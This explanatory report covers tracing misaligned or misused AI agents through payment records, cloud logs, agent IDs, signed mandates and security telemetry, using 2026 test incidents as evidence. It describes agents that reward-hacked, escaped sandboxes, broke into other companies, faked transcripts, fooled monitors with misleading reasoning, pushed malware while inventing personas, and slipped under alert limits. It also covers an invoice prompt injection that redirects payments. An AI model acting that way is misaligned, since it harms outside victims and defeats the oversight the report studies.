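The last row assumes an agent that starts on the first day of a 30-day month and runs until the bill arrives. Amazon Web Services says on its China site that it produces each month's bill between the 3rd and 5th of the next month. The DN42 operator was lucky that the charge came sooner.

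A budget alert would have made little difference. New AWS accounts at the University of Illinois start with a monthly budget of $500 and trigger an email at 80% of it, according to the university's *Amazon Web Services (AWS), Cost Control Best Practices*. The DN42 agent would have passed that $400 threshold in about an hour and a half. If the email had come 24 hours later, the bill would already have been around $6,900.

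The formula counts money, which is a poor measure of some harms. The $75-a-day agent costs its operator only $2,400 before the monthly bill arrives, but in those 32 days it can send fraudulent messages or look for weaknesses in other people's computers. Low spending reduces what the delay costs the operator and makes the agent harder to notice, but it doesn't make the agent any less dangerous to other people.

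Alerts on the command log also take work to handle, because honest customers launch large servers too, and somebody has to check each alert within minutes for the small figures in the table's first row to apply. Tobias Schmidt, an AWS consultant quoted by InfoQ, would therefore begin with prevention. An operator can block an agent's account from launching expensive types of server, and keep the alerts and budgets for whatever gets past that rule. An operator who wants the agent to do harm would leave the rule out, so the cloud company would have to impose its own limit.

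The earliest warning about the DN42 agent came from people who read its request. Members of the network were discussing the request in their chat channel by 8:47 on the first morning, and at 10:24 one of them wrote that the plan to index the network was slightly concerning. They suspected an unwelcome scan, and one thought it might be a scam. But they couldn't see the AWS account, and AWS had no reason to read a hobbyists' chat channel.

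## Finding out which agent is behind an account

The DN42 agent introduced itself as an AI, which is unusual. A ledger normally identifies only the customer, and several agents may share that customer's account. OpenAI's Dots and Meta's Muse, two personal agents, act through accounts that their users connect. Suppose a woman lets one agent order groceries and another book travel on the same card, which she sometimes uses herself. If a $900 payment looks wrong, her bank can't tell from the name on the account whether she or one of the agents made it. The bank can freeze the card, which blocks her and both agents, or call her, though she may not know which agent paid.

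An agent that logs in with its user's password can look like the user in the service's records. The OpenID Foundation (2026), which develops standards for online identity, told the American standards agency NIST that the most pressing security threat from agents today is people sharing their login credentials with them. *SoK* (2026), a survey of blockchain payments between agents, describes a similar problem with cryptographic keys, where a system can confirm that a key is valid without learning which agent used it or on whose behalf.

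Investigators need to know which agent acted and which person or company is responsible for it. Most proposed remedies identify one better than the other.

### Identifiers and activity logs

*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposes giving an ID to each instance of an AI system, where an instance is roughly one chat session with one user. The ID contains a unique string and can link to other information, such as previous incidents and the IDs of any agents that created the instance or that it created. The woman's two agents would send her bank different IDs, so the bank could block one and leave the other running. A user account can't do this because it doesn't distinguish between a user's agents. An access token for a hotel-booking service can't either, because it doesn't identify the agent to anyone else.

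The deployer, the company that runs the agent for its user, would create the ID and send it with each request. An attacker could alter the ID on the way, which ordinary web encryption prevents, or invent one in the deployer's name, which a digital signature prevents. An attacker could also attach a genuine ID to a different agent, and preventing this requires a cryptographic link between the ID and the particular message. Even with all these protections, a user could still lend an ID to someone else.

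An ID can be linked to a user without revealing the user's name to the bank. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) compares this to a car's number plate, which a registry connects to a person. A trusted intermediary could hold the names and release them only to authorised parties.

Activity logs would show what the agent did. Chan suggests that deployers and the services that agents use should record some of an agent's inputs and outputs, in more detail where the risk is higher. If the bank's record included an ID, an investigator would know which deployer's log to ask for.

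These measures suit misaligned agents best. In one of the 2024 paper's scenarios, an agent malfunctions and disrupts several websites. Each site could revoke the agent's access, but the agent would move on to other sites. If the agent has an ID, all the sites can report the same agent to its deployer, who can shut it down and tell the user.

### Registering agents

Denton's proposed register of agents' wallets could also record who is responsible for each agent. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (2026) describes such a system for China. A person proves their identity once to a national identity service and receives a digital identifier. For each new agent, they register its public key and get a credential that links the key to their identifier. Sub-agents that use the same tool server as their parent inherit the link and the parent's keys.

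An investigator could trace any of these agents to a person but could not tell from the shared keys which sub-agent had acted. The paper acknowledges that the single identity check also makes it easier to use a front man. A fraudster could pay somebody to prove their identity once and then register dozens of agents in that person's name.

A bank must also be able to check a registration quickly. Before lending to a company, a bank looks it up in a state registry and contacts its managers, which would take too long for an agent's card payment. *How to Count AIs* (2026) points instead to the certificates that browsers use to verify websites, and estimates that each check would take 100 to 300 milliseconds. A card issuer has about a second to approve a payment, so that would be fast enough.

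### Following one signed payment

Payment companies are working on a different kind of evidence, which proves what the user authorised. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) uses "mandates", digitally signed records of the user's permission. Anyone with the matching public key can check a signature made with a private key, and the check fails if the record has changed since it was signed. AP2's specification, *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, has one mandate for the purchase and another for the payment.

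In an example from AP2's *Payment Mandate*, an agent may spend up to $200 at one shop within an hour, and it makes a purchase for $199. The payment would go as follows:

1. The agent drafts the limits. A "trusted surface", a screen run by ordinary code instead of a language model, shows them to the user. The user signs them, or a trusted company that provides the agent does. The limits include the agent's public key, so that nobody without the matching private key can use them.
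2. The agent fills a basket, and the shop signs the details.
3. The agent signs a final payment mandate with the shop's name, the $199, the card and a hash of the signed basket. A hash is a short code calculated from a document, and in practice no other document produces the same code.
4. The credential provider, the firm that supplies the card details, checks the signatures and compares the payment with the limits. If everything matches, it releases a credential for this purchase. The card network may make the same checks.
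5. The shop checks the purchase mandate, and its payment processor checks that the credential is meant for this basket. Both then return receipts.

In the published example, the key used to sign the limits is labeled as belonging to the agent's provider. The proof that the user agreed is therefore only as reliable as the provider.

The specification has no separate role for the bank that issued the card, but a bank can act as the credential provider and could then check a lot.

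| Question | Can the bank check it from the payment mandate? |
|---|---|
| Did the user or a trusted provider approve the limits? | Yes |
| Is the payment below $200, on time and to the right shop? | Yes |
| Did the holder of the agent's key sign it? | Yes |
| What did the agent buy? | No, the mandate has only the hash of the basket |
| Which model is the agent running on? | No, there is no standard field for this |
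| Why did the agent buy it? | No |

AP2 also lets the user set a total budget for repeated payments, and whoever verifies the payments has to keep a running total. This would give a bank the budget figure that ordinary payment records lack, though a fraudster could still sign a high budget. A hijacked agent that buys the wrong thing for $199 from the right shop also passes every check on the payment.

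Mastercard's *Verifiable Intent* (2026), a draft specification developed with Google, uses a chain of three signatures when the agent acts alone. The credential provider vouches for the user's key for about a year. The user's device signs limits that last between 24 hours and 30 days. The agent signs the final payment with a signature that lasts about five minutes. The card network receives the payment details and the shop receives the basket, with a shared reference for matching them later. Kaushik, chief technology officer of the FIDO Alliance, an industry body for login standards, writes that card issuers could check this evidence themselves. Google and Mastercard have given both schemes to the Alliance to turn into common standards.

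Visa's scheme mainly helps the shop. Visa's *Getting started with Trusted Agent Protocol* explains that the agent signs its request to the shop's website, and the shop verifies the signature with the agent's public key. Shops check signatures against Visa's registry of approved agents, according to VentureBeat's *Visa just launched a protocol to secure the AI shopping boom*. Payment data was optional for agents when the scheme launched in October 2025, so a shop may know that an agent is buying when the customer's bank does not.

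### The pilots of autumn 2026

Banks and payment companies call this kind of checking "know your agent", after the "know your customer" rules. Gordon (2026), in *'Know your agent'*, reports that Zhuoqun Bian of Ant Digital Technologies, a Chinese technology company, summed it up as asking who the agent is, whom it belongs to and who authorised it. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) proposes that firms also ask what the agent is capable of and who can pause it or dispute its actions.

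*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) notes that agent platforms increasingly issue their own identifiers, each in its own format. In September 2026 Ant International, a related payments company, began working with Mastercard and Visa on ways for card networks, digital wallets and marketplaces to recognise each other's trusted agents.

*Know-Your-Agent Testing Targets Agentic Payment Fraud* (Daly, 2026) describes two pilots. In the first, which uses live payments, an agent starts paying an invoice that the buyer has already approved. Billtrust, which handles invoices for suppliers, identifies the agent through Visa's protocol, and BILL, which handles payments for buyers, completes the payment. In the second, an agent belonging to the South Korean card company Hyundai Card managed a euro account at Kinexys, J.P. Morgan's blockchain business. When the agent asked to exchange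 currency, Kinexys verified its identity and compared the request with a signed mandate. A Kinexys agent could then make the trade, pass the request to a person or refuse it.

The second pilot has completed its first phase, but Daly doesn't say how much fraud either pilot stopped or how many honest agents it refused. Both pilots involved agents from known companies that had agreed to take part. They are evidence that honest agents can identify themselves, which is useful because fraud software often flags such agents as fraudulent. Lev Brodsky of FinteqHub, a payments technology company, gives the example of a purchase at 3 a.m. from a cloud server, which looks suspicious but is routine for an agent. The pilots did not test whether the checks would catch a dishonest agent.

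Certification can even attract untrustworthy applicants. Chan and colleagues (2025) give the example of TRUSTe, a company that certified websites' privacy policies, often without checking. One study found that sites with its certificate were significantly less trustworthy than sites without it.

### Whether unregistered agents stand out

The obvious weakness of registration is that harmful operators can choose not to register their agents. Supporters answer that unregistered agents will then stand out. This works only if nearly all honest operators register their agents, harmful operators find it hard to register under a false or borrowed name, and the bank can tell an unregistered agent from a person.

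The last condition is the hardest to meet. Suppose a bank has a million accounts, 990,000 used only by people and 10,000 used by agents. A hundred of the agents are harmful, and none of those are registered. The bank's software recognises every agent but also mistakes some people for agents. The bank flags every account that seems to have an unregistered agent. The table gives the share of flagged accounts that have a harmful agent.

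| Honest agents that register | Software mistakes 1% of people for agents | Software mistakes 0.01% of people for agents |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5% | 1% |
| Half | 0.7% | 2% |
| 99% | 1% | 34% |

If the software is wrong about one person in a hundred, it flags 9,900 innocent people, and near-universal registration only raises the share of correct flags from 0.5% to 1%. If it is wrong about one in ten thousand, the same registration raises that share to a third. Registration therefore helps a bank much more if the bank can already recognise agents reliably, which banks can't yet do.

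Identifying agents may also get harder. The 2025 paper describes CAPTCHAs as unreliable and suggests looking for customers who act faster than a person could, but an agent can slow down. Services could instead encourage agents to register, for example by offering registered agents a separate channel with fewer limits. When Chan and colleagues wrote, agents had trouble with websites designed for people and would have gained a lot from such a channel. They warned that this incentive might not last as agents improved.

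A bank could avoid guessing by requiring every risky payment to come from either a registered agent or a proven human. Chan raises this possibility but notes that agents might forge or steal identity documents. The requirement would also inconvenience customers who have never used an agent. Chan and colleagues (2024) recommend a milder rule that limits how often agents without IDs can use a service and reserves strict requirements for uses such as large financial transactions. This would slow a harmful agent without locking out everyone who runs their own software, but an operator could avoid the strict requirements by dividing a large payment into small ones.

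People who run their own agents also need a way to get an ID. Both papers from 2024 use as a model Let's Encrypt, a non-profit that automatically issues free website certificates. Free, automatic IDs would bring in many more honest operators, but without an identity check, fraudsters could get them just as easily.

### Identity checks on cloud customers

A cloud company has records of the workload, so it might recognise a large group of agents even if the bank can't. Chan suggests that cloud companies look for large deployments, find out whether they involve agents, and ask the customer for proof of measures such as identifiers and logs. Chan also cites a 2023 proposal by Janet Egan and Lennart Heim to apply "know your customer" checks to companies that rent out computing power.

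Such checks would help most where the payment doesn't identify anyone, as with a server paid for in cryptocurrency. The provider would have a verified name to give investigators, and could notice when one person opened a dozen accounts. The checks would help less with stolen computing power, since the verified name would be the victim's. An operator could also get around them by keeping their usage small at each of several providers or by using their own hardware.

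Checking only large deployments would exempt most customers and limit the loss of privacy, which could otherwise be large because a few companies run much of the world's cloud computing. But the threshold would have to depend on more than the customer's bill, since an agent costing $75 a day can do serious harm.

### Who may join the records

Even with good identifiers, the evidence on one agent may be in three places: the payment record at the bank, the workload record at the cloud company and the trajectory at the deployer. The operator of a misaligned agent can usually hand over all three, but investigators generally need legal authority to get them if the agent is being misused.

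Chan, Kolt and colleagues work through a case of this kind. A user has an agent create several sub-agents, some with different deployers, to make fraudulent phone calls. The phone company records each sub-agent's ID with the call. After victims complain, the company passes the records to the police, who may get a warrant for the deployers' logs. The IDs link each sub-agent to the original agent, and through it to the user. The police could also try to trace the sub-agents' internet addresses, so the paper concludes that IDs would save time but would not necessarily allow an investigation that was otherwise impossible.

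In this scenario the police, not the phone company, join the records. Chan and colleagues leave open who else should be able to ask an intermediary to identify an agent's user, and on what conditions. Data protection law may limit the options, because an agent's logs can contain personal data. In one precedent, the US Commodity Futures Trading Commission collects identifying information on traders above a certain size so that it can add up their positions across accounts and brokers. A similar rule for agents would let a regulator join the records of the largest operators without giving every bank access to trajectories.

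Legal access is useless if the records no longer exist. When Chan wrote in 2024, Google's no-logging option for its language models kept logs for only 72 hours. If an American bank takes the full 30 days to file a suspicious activity report, the trajectory could be deleted weeks before investigators read the report. Letting the bank ask the deployer to preserve a particular log, without letting the bank read it, would avoid this problem with little loss of privacy.

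### Who pays when an agent is deceived

Identifying the agent doesn't settle who bears the loss from a fraudulent payment. RUSI's *AI is Becoming a Fraud Intermediary. Are Payment Rules Ready?*, a December 2026 commentary from a British security think tank, describes a hypothetical very small business whose agent pays routine invoices below £1,000. A fraudster sends an invoice with hidden text telling the agent to use new bank details, and the agent does so without the owner ever seeing the payment.

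British law has two ways to get the money back, and neither clearly applies. Banks must refund payments that the customer did not authorise, but customers can consent in advance, so the bank can argue that the owner authorised the agent to pay invoices. Since October 2024, banks have also had to reimburse consumers, charities and very small businesses whom a fraudster tricks into sending money. But the definition of this fraud covers someone who manipulates, deceives or persuades "a consumer", and here the fraudster deceived only the software.

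RUSI's commentary argues that much depends on what the owner consented to. Permission to pay existing suppliers using verified bank details is much narrower than permission to choose whom to pay. A signed mandate could record which permission the owner gave, and a list of allowed payees might have stopped the payment. AP2's entry for a payee contains an ID, a name and sometimes a website, but no bank account number, so somebody would still have to keep a reliable record of which account belongs to which supplier.

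Mandates could also work against customers. If a customer had signed a broad one, the bank would have strong evidence that the payment was authorised and could refuse a refund. AP2 and Verifiable Intent both supply evidence but leave others to resolve disputes and decide who bears the loss. If the law puts the loss on banks, they will have a reason to insist on narrow mandates and turn away agents they can't identify. Banks will have less reason to pay for the checks if customers bear the loss, and those who do have a reason will mostly be small businesses that can't see where the money went.

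## What first revealed the agents in the 2026 incidents

In the summer of 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, each found that agents they were testing had attacked or deceived outsiders on the live internet. Investigators had only the ordinary records of the organisations involved, without agent IDs or signed mandates. The cases are the best field evidence so far on which records reveal a misaligned agent, and how soon. But the sample is skewed, because every case happened during a test of hacking ability in which the testers had switched off some of the usual safeguards.

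### Alerts at OpenAI and Hugging Face

The largest incident began during ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can exploit flaws in software. OpenAI ran the test in an environment meant to have no internet access. According to OpenAI's technical report, the test has 898 tasks, including 198 that no model has ever solved, and agents given those 198 often looked for ways to cheat. They turned an internal service for downloading software packages into a message board and reached the internet through it. Between July 11 and July 13, they broke into part of the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets.

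| Date | What somebody noticed | In which record | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 27 | A scan of OpenAI's research network | OpenAI's security telemetry | On-call staff traced it to an ExploitGym run and advised that the run need not stop |
| July 4–5 | The package service had crashed under heavy use | OpenAI's system monitoring | Staff found signs of a takeover, rebuilt the service and resumed hacking tests on July 7 |
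| By July 13 | Several suspicious signals that belonged together | Hugging Face's security telemetry | Hugging Face cut off network access |
| July 19 | Unusual activity involving internal identities | OpenAI's security telemetry | Staff began stopping the tests five and a half hours later |
| July 20 | The same stolen credentials | Both companies' investigation records | OpenAI blocked ExploitGym and disclosed the incident the next day |

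The first alert came two weeks before the break-in at Hugging Face, and the staff who handled it worked out that agents were using the package service as a message board. Another OpenAI team had seen both message-board activity and forbidden internet access around May 26. But OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response still did not know about the message board on July 5. The telemetry had worked, so making it more sensitive would not have fixed this. OpenAI is now writing rules on which signals staff must escalate and to whom.

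Staff discovered the takeover partly by luck. The agents had used the package service so heavily that it crashed on July 4, and staff noticed the takeover while trying to restore the service. Agents that used it less might have kept control for longer.

Hugging Face had no access to the agents' trajectories and noticed the intrusion in its own logs. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, credits a system in which a language model separates important security signals from everyday noise. Several signals together revealed the intrusion. The company's later timeline, as summarised in noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, adds that several security tools had produced signals during the attack, but nobody raised their priority or put them together in time.

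The agents first obtained internal data early on Saturday, July 11. Their last recorded action came nearly 58 hours later, on Monday afternoon, after Hugging Face had cut off access. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious signal pages someone within minutes on any day of the week.

Telemetry suited this attack because it can record attempts as well as results. Fortune (2026) reports that most of the agents' roughly 17,600 actions failed, and that every destructive command they sent to a cloud service was a dry run, which tests a command without carrying it out. Failed commands and dry runs change nothing, so they would hardly show on a cloud bill, but a command log can list every one.

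The logs were still hard to read. The agents had encoded much of their traffic, and a simple search found only a quarter of the stolen credentials that Hugging Face recovered after decoding the traffic. The company used language models to reconstruct the attack from more than 17,000 recorded events. The commercial models it tried first blocked the requests because their safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker, so it ran a downloadable model, GLM-5.2, on its own machines. The resulting account detailed what the agents had done but not who was running them, and on July 16 Hugging Face still did not know which model was behind the attack.

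### How the two companies matched their records

OpenAI didn't know either. On July 17 it contacted Hugging Face as a customer, to find out whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data.

The alert that led to the answer was about agents taking over parts of OpenAI's own infrastructure, which had played no part in the attack on Hugging Face. It came at 12:03 UTC on July 19, and staff began stopping the tests at 17:37. In between, the agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the sensors of OpenAI's security monitoring tool. OpenAI doesn't report that they used these credentials to interfere with the tool. But security telemetry is less independent than a bank's records if an agent can take over the machines that produce it.

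On July 20 OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored in an outside account. They warned Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of those credentials after the intrusion. Hugging Face's investigators had also found the same storage account and the address of OpenAI's package service. These matches connected the attack to OpenAI's agents nine days after the break-in began.

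Once the companies shared information, they found the link in less than a day, without a court order. This was possible because OpenAI, which operated the misaligned agents, wanted to know what they had done. A criminal running the same agents would not have contacted Hugging Face, which might then have had only an address and a storage account to give the police.

### What the agents' reasoning would have shown

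OpenAI estimates that its current chain-of-thought monitoring would have caught the first relevant activity and paged its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. At the time, OpenAI had focused this monitoring on internal coding rather than research tests. In preliminary experiments, it also took the model that reviews risky actions in Codex, its coding product, and ran it on transcripts from the incident. The model would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each transcript tested.

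METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), carried out by two METR staff and a researcher from the safety organisation Redwood Research, found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the main message board between July 8 and July 13. About 700 of them joined the attack. The board appeared more than two days before the break-in, and the agents mentioned it openly in their reasoning. One wrote, "OH MY GOD! There is a shared message board", which even a simple monitor could have flagged as suspicious.

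OpenAI made its estimate in hindsight, however, when it already knew what to look for, and it gives no figure for how many harmless runs the same monitor would have flagged. An alert also prevents nothing unless somebody acts on it, and in June the staff who received one let the test continue. Under OpenAI's new procedure, staff who receive one of the most severe alerts should pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This change may matter as much as the monitor. The independent review didn't test the estimate. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, notes in a summary with the same title that the review didn't cover the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards.

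The review did explain the agents' motives, which Hugging Face could not learn from its logs. Within hours of starting the message board, the agents had worked out how to produce the secret code that counted as a correct answer. But they wrongly believed that the test's automatic scorer would read their transcripts and reject a code obtained by cheating. Even with the agents' written reasoning available, METR and OpenAI differ on why they attacked Hugging Face. METR concludes that they did it mainly to learn how the scorer worked, so that they could trick it. OpenAI puts more weight on their wish to steal the solutions.

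The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had around 1,300 extremely long transcripts to analyze. They had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. They used about $400,000 in free credits for running models, or roughly $300 per transcript, though some of the credits paid for experiments.

Some of the transcripts were also inaccurate. The agents had found a way to make a transcript display one command while a different one ran, and METR found this in about 7% of the transcripts it examined. OpenAI states that it observed attempts to manipulate these records, but that none affected the logs its monitors read. The two accounts are hard to reconcile, unless OpenAI means that the agents never altered the stored logs. Greenblatt didn't see them succeed in altering those logs, and all the false entries the reviewers saw were small tests that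 were easy to notice. A record of system calls could still have shown which command ran.

### Anthropic's search through old transcripts

Anthropic learned of its own incidents only because OpenAI had disclosed its incidents first. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that staff began searching old test transcripts on July 23, two days after OpenAI's disclosure. They stopped all hacking tests that day and identified three incidents the next day, the earliest from April. They began notifying the affected organisations on July 27.

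This first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, missed the fourth incident, from January, because an AI agent that helped choose the transcripts had overlooked a set from runs with internet access. Staff found that set in August while collecting transcripts to share with METR. The later search of 481 million transcripts found no other case as severe. Reading transcripts therefore revealed the incidents, but it revealed the oldest ones about three to seven months after they happened.

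In one incident, Claude Opus 4.7 confused a real company with the fictional target of its exercise, downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. None of the three organisations affected in the first group of incidents had detected the activity before Anthropic found it. Hugging Face's success with telemetry is therefore not typical of smaller or less alert companies.

Anthropic and Irregular, the company that ran the test environment, had access to warning signs. In another incident, an internal research model scanned roughly 9,000 targets on the internet, which should stand out in the network logs of a test meant to have no internet access. Anthropic concedes that both companies could have reviewed the logs and transcripts more thoroughly. It later explained that it monitored some high-risk tests live but generally checked only a sample of transcripts, and only after the runs had finished.

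A live monitor would have had time to work, because each run involved 10 to 34 hours of activity. In the January case, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its task impossible. It tried to give up eight times, but the command for doing so didn't work, and it went on to break into a third party's machine. A simple alert for agents that repeatedly try to abandon a task would have flagged this run.

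### Claude Mythos 5 and the phone number

The incident that came closest to leaving a financial record involved Claude Mythos 5. The model was working on a hacking exercise and had been told, wrongly, that it had no internet access. It decided to publish a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. It needed an email address to register, and the email providers it tried required a phone number, which cost money.

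The model tried to use credentials for online payment companies and looked for cryptocurrency to spend. It also entered a well-known test card number on a real Stripe checkout page for a $1 payment. If it submitted the form, Stripe would have recorded one failed payment, which looks the same as a programmer's mistake. None of its attempts to pay worked. It then found a free, disposable email service that PyPI had not blocked and used it to register.

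Lack of money delayed the agent but did not stop it. Its failed payments would have been a very weak warning even to someone watching for them.

The agent did have to deal with one record-keeper, though. PyPI's own security systems removed the package after about an hour. A package registry is an external ledger, so the ledger's keeper responded before Anthropic knew that anything had happened. The systems probably examined the code itself, and a bank can't examine a payment that way. Before the removal, fifteen systems had installed the package, apparently all of them belonging to security companies that check new software. One leaked credentials, which the agent used to get into that company's database. The removal didn't stop the agent, which was preparing another package when its session ran out of time.

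### Monitors re-run on the transcripts

After the incidents, Anthropic ran several of its monitors on the transcripts of the first three.

| Monitor | Mythos 5 | Opus 4.7 | Internal research model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline monitor that reads the reasoning | About 1% of actions flagged, so probably missed | About 50% of actions flagged during the attack | Caught, because the model wrote that it had done harm |
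| Same monitor without the reasoning | About 50% of actions flagged | No figure given | Probably missed |
| Auto mode, which checks each action before it runs | 66% of actions blocked | 55% blocked | 7% blocked |
| Filters against hacking requests | Over 40% of turns flagged | Over 40% flagged | Over 40% flagged |

The most worrying result involved Mythos 5, which kept writing, falsely, that the internet around it was simulated. This led the offline monitor to classify its actions as harmless. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and left the actions and their results, the share of flagged actions rose from about 1% to about 50%. In METR's January test, by contrast, reading the reasoning had helped monitors because it tended to reveal the side task the agents were hiding.

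The same transcript contained evidence against the model's excuse that the systems were not real. When Anthropic showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 the results of its actions one at a time, the copies judged 79% of the results to come from real systems. During the incident, the model's reasoning had clearly recognised this in only about 1% of cases. Early on, it had written that uploading the package to the real PyPI would be wrong, but it then convinced itself that the PyPI it was using was not real.

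Claude's reasoning also persuaded human readers. In July, Anthropic reported that Claude had believed its targets were part of the exercise. Anthropic later withdrew that confident claim because it had relied on what Claude wrote about its own beliefs. PyPI's security systems checked only the package, so Claude's reasoning could not distort the result.

Monitors should not ignore reasoning. The internal research model's actions looked like an ordinary hacking exercise, and the offline monitor caught it only because the model wrote about the harm in its reasoning. A developer could run the monitor both with and without the reasoning and investigate if either run raised a flag. This would have caught every case in these three transcripts, but it would also produce more false alarms, and nobody has published how many.

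The results in the other two rows are weaker than they look. Anthropic's filters against hacking requests reacted within the first 7,000 tokens, probably because the instructions described an offensive exercise. They would have stopped an authorised test just as quickly, so their high scores don't show that they can recognise an agent that has gone beyond an authorised test. Auto mode was more selective but blocked few of the research model's actions, perhaps because auto mode's instructions allow hacking exercises. When an action was blocked, Mythos 5 often tried something similar, though in limited tests auto mode usually blocked that too.

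In August, Anthropic introduced a live monitor designed for this problem. It looks for agents that aggressively probe their test environment, try to escape from it or unexpectedly gain internet access. When it finds one, it blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic reports that its new blocking monitors reliably catch the behaviour in these incidents, but it built them after seeing the incidents and gives no detection rate. Their task is easier than the offline monitor's, because whether an agent has reached the internet doesn't depend on what the agent believes.

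### The AISI case

AISI had given its agents internet access on purpose, so that question would not have helped it. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a hacking exercise with seven models. In ten runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people or organisations, 17 of them by Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst case, an agent submitted harmful code to a real open-source project on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and invented several people to press the project's maintainer to accept it.

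The maintainer rejected the agent's submission. A student at the University of Texas at Dallas had warned that it contained malware, according to SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent*, which cites Reuters. The agent then used another false account to discredit the student. The student and the maintainer had only the public record on GitHub, which showed the code and comments but not the agent's reasoning. That record was enough to reject the code, but AISI did not learn from it that one of its agents was responsible.

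AISI found out on the morning of July 28, when its own security monitoring flagged data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Staff began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes and soon found the code submission. Within an hour of the alert, they had ended every run and isolated the machines. The unauthorised behaviour had started on July 25 and lasted about three days.

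AISI and OpenAI each received an alert about odd network activity and traced it to a hacking test, but only AISI stopped the test at once. Its decision was easier because its staff had found malicious code aimed at a real project and because OpenAI's disclosure had come out a week earlier. Back in June, few people would have expected a test to end in a break-in at another company.

GitHub was a less dependable ledger than a bank. When people challenged the submission, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. It also left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same exercise, and later agents found these messages and reused its accounts and files. AISI had to notify GitHub before the two organisations could remove this material.

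### Why no payment record came first

Telemetry also first revealed the activity of ROME, an agent developed at Alibaba. *Let It Flow*, the paper that introduced ROME, describes firewall alerts about traffic from the developers' training servers, some of it typical of cryptocurrency mining. The developers compared the times of the alerts with records of the training runs and traced the traffic to the agent. The alerts came before anyone noticed a cost. Mining turns computing power into money, but the agent was using its developer's own machines, which made the case less suited to ledger monitoring than it might seem.

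Most of the early signals in these incidents were security telemetry. The exceptions were a crashed service, a package registry's security checks, people reading code, and a search through old transcripts. No payment record gave the first warning in any of the incidents. Trajectory monitors did not catch any of the agents live either, largely because the developers had not been running them on these tests.

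The agents left little trace in payment records because they hardly needed to buy anything. Their developers and testers supplied the computing power, and the agents used free services and other people's leaked credentials for the rest. Hundreds of agents attacked Hugging Face and, as far as OpenAI reports, bought nothing. This is strong evidence against relying on payment records to find misaligned agents inside AI companies, even when they operate on a large scale.

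It is much weaker evidence about agents elsewhere. The DN42 agent's operator learned of its spending from a card charge, although hobbyists had become suspicious of the agent's request the day before. None of these tests involved fraud, in which an agent has to move money at some point. The public may also never hear about some cases. AI companies and AISI chose to publish their incidents, but an American bank that reports an agent's account to the authorities cannot legally reveal the report.

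## What happens when behaviour adapts to the monitor

The agents in the 2026 incidents had little chance to learn what the monitors around them detected. But money launderers have had decades to study their banks, and training can adapt a model to a monitor within a single run. Once behaviour has adapted, a record can lose its value in three ways: someone alters it, someone disguises what an accurate entry means, or the behaviour moves somewhere nobody monitors.

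| What goes wrong | In a ledger | In a trajectory |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody alters the record | A bank employee leaves a name off a cash report | An agent makes the transcript show a command that didn't run |
| The record is accurate but misleading | A front company pays a real invoice for a false purpose | The agent takes a shortcut and doesn't mention it |
| The behaviour moves | Payments shift from banks to cryptocurrency | The agent works through software the monitor doesn't cover |

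### Altering the record

Altering a bank's ledger usually takes an insider, like the TD Bank employees who falsified cash reports. An agent's trajectory is more exposed to tampering, because the agent writes much of it and may be able to access the machine that stores it.

*Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin et al., 2025), a Google DeepMind paper on markets where AI agents trade with one another, proposes giving agents' logs some of the protection of a ledger. Agents' decisions would go into an append-only log, in which nobody can change old entries, and each entry would include a hash of the one before. If someone edited entry 50, its hash would no longer match the one stored in entry 51. But this protects entries only after they are written, so if an agent recorded a false reason for a payment, the log would preserve that false reason.

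### Staying below the limit

A bank correctly records each cash deposit even when the customer has split up a larger sum to stay below the $10,000 reporting limit.

Economists call this bunching. They measure it by comparing the number of transactions just below a limit with the number they would expect if the limit didn't exist. The figures below are made up.

| Size of deposit | Expected without a limit | Actual |
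|---|---|---|
| $9,001–$9,500 | 200 | 200 |
| $9,501–$10,000 | 190 | 400 |
| $10,001–$10,500 | 180 | 60 |

This bank has 210 more deposits than expected just below the limit. If it investigated all 400 in that band, it would find that about half were deliberately kept under the limit, a far higher rate than the 4% of alerts that became reports at large American banks. Bunching therefore shows that some customers are avoiding the limit, but not which ones. It is less useful for monitoring a single agent, whose few payments would not produce a visible excess. The expected number is also partly a guess, because people like round sums such as $10,000.

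Tomašev and colleagues expect advanced agents to stay just under fixed limits too. For example, an agent could slow a burst of transactions to avoid triggering a circuit breaker, an automatic rule that halts or slows activity when it passes a set level. They see this as a case of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure becomes unreliable once people aim at it. They report no test of this prediction.

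A limit can still cap losses after it has stopped catching anyone. The hijacked agent described earlier sends $50 to a new recipient every ten seconds, at a bank that blocks the tenth new recipient in a day. If the agent learns the rule, it can pay nine people a day without triggering an alert, but it then takes only $450 a day instead of $432,000. An operator with a hundred such accounts could still take $45,000 a day, so the cap's effectiveness depends on how well the bank can connect accounts.

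### Accurate entries with a false explanation

A bank interprets its ledger entries using facts that customers supply, such as who owns an account and what a payment is for. An agent or its operator can falsify those facts without altering the ledger. The best-documented cases come from sanctions evasion. *Algorithms of Evasion* (Arnold, 2026), a paper for the security think tank RUSI, looks for signs of AI in such evasion. Arnold used to investigate North Korea's sanctions breaches for the United Nations.

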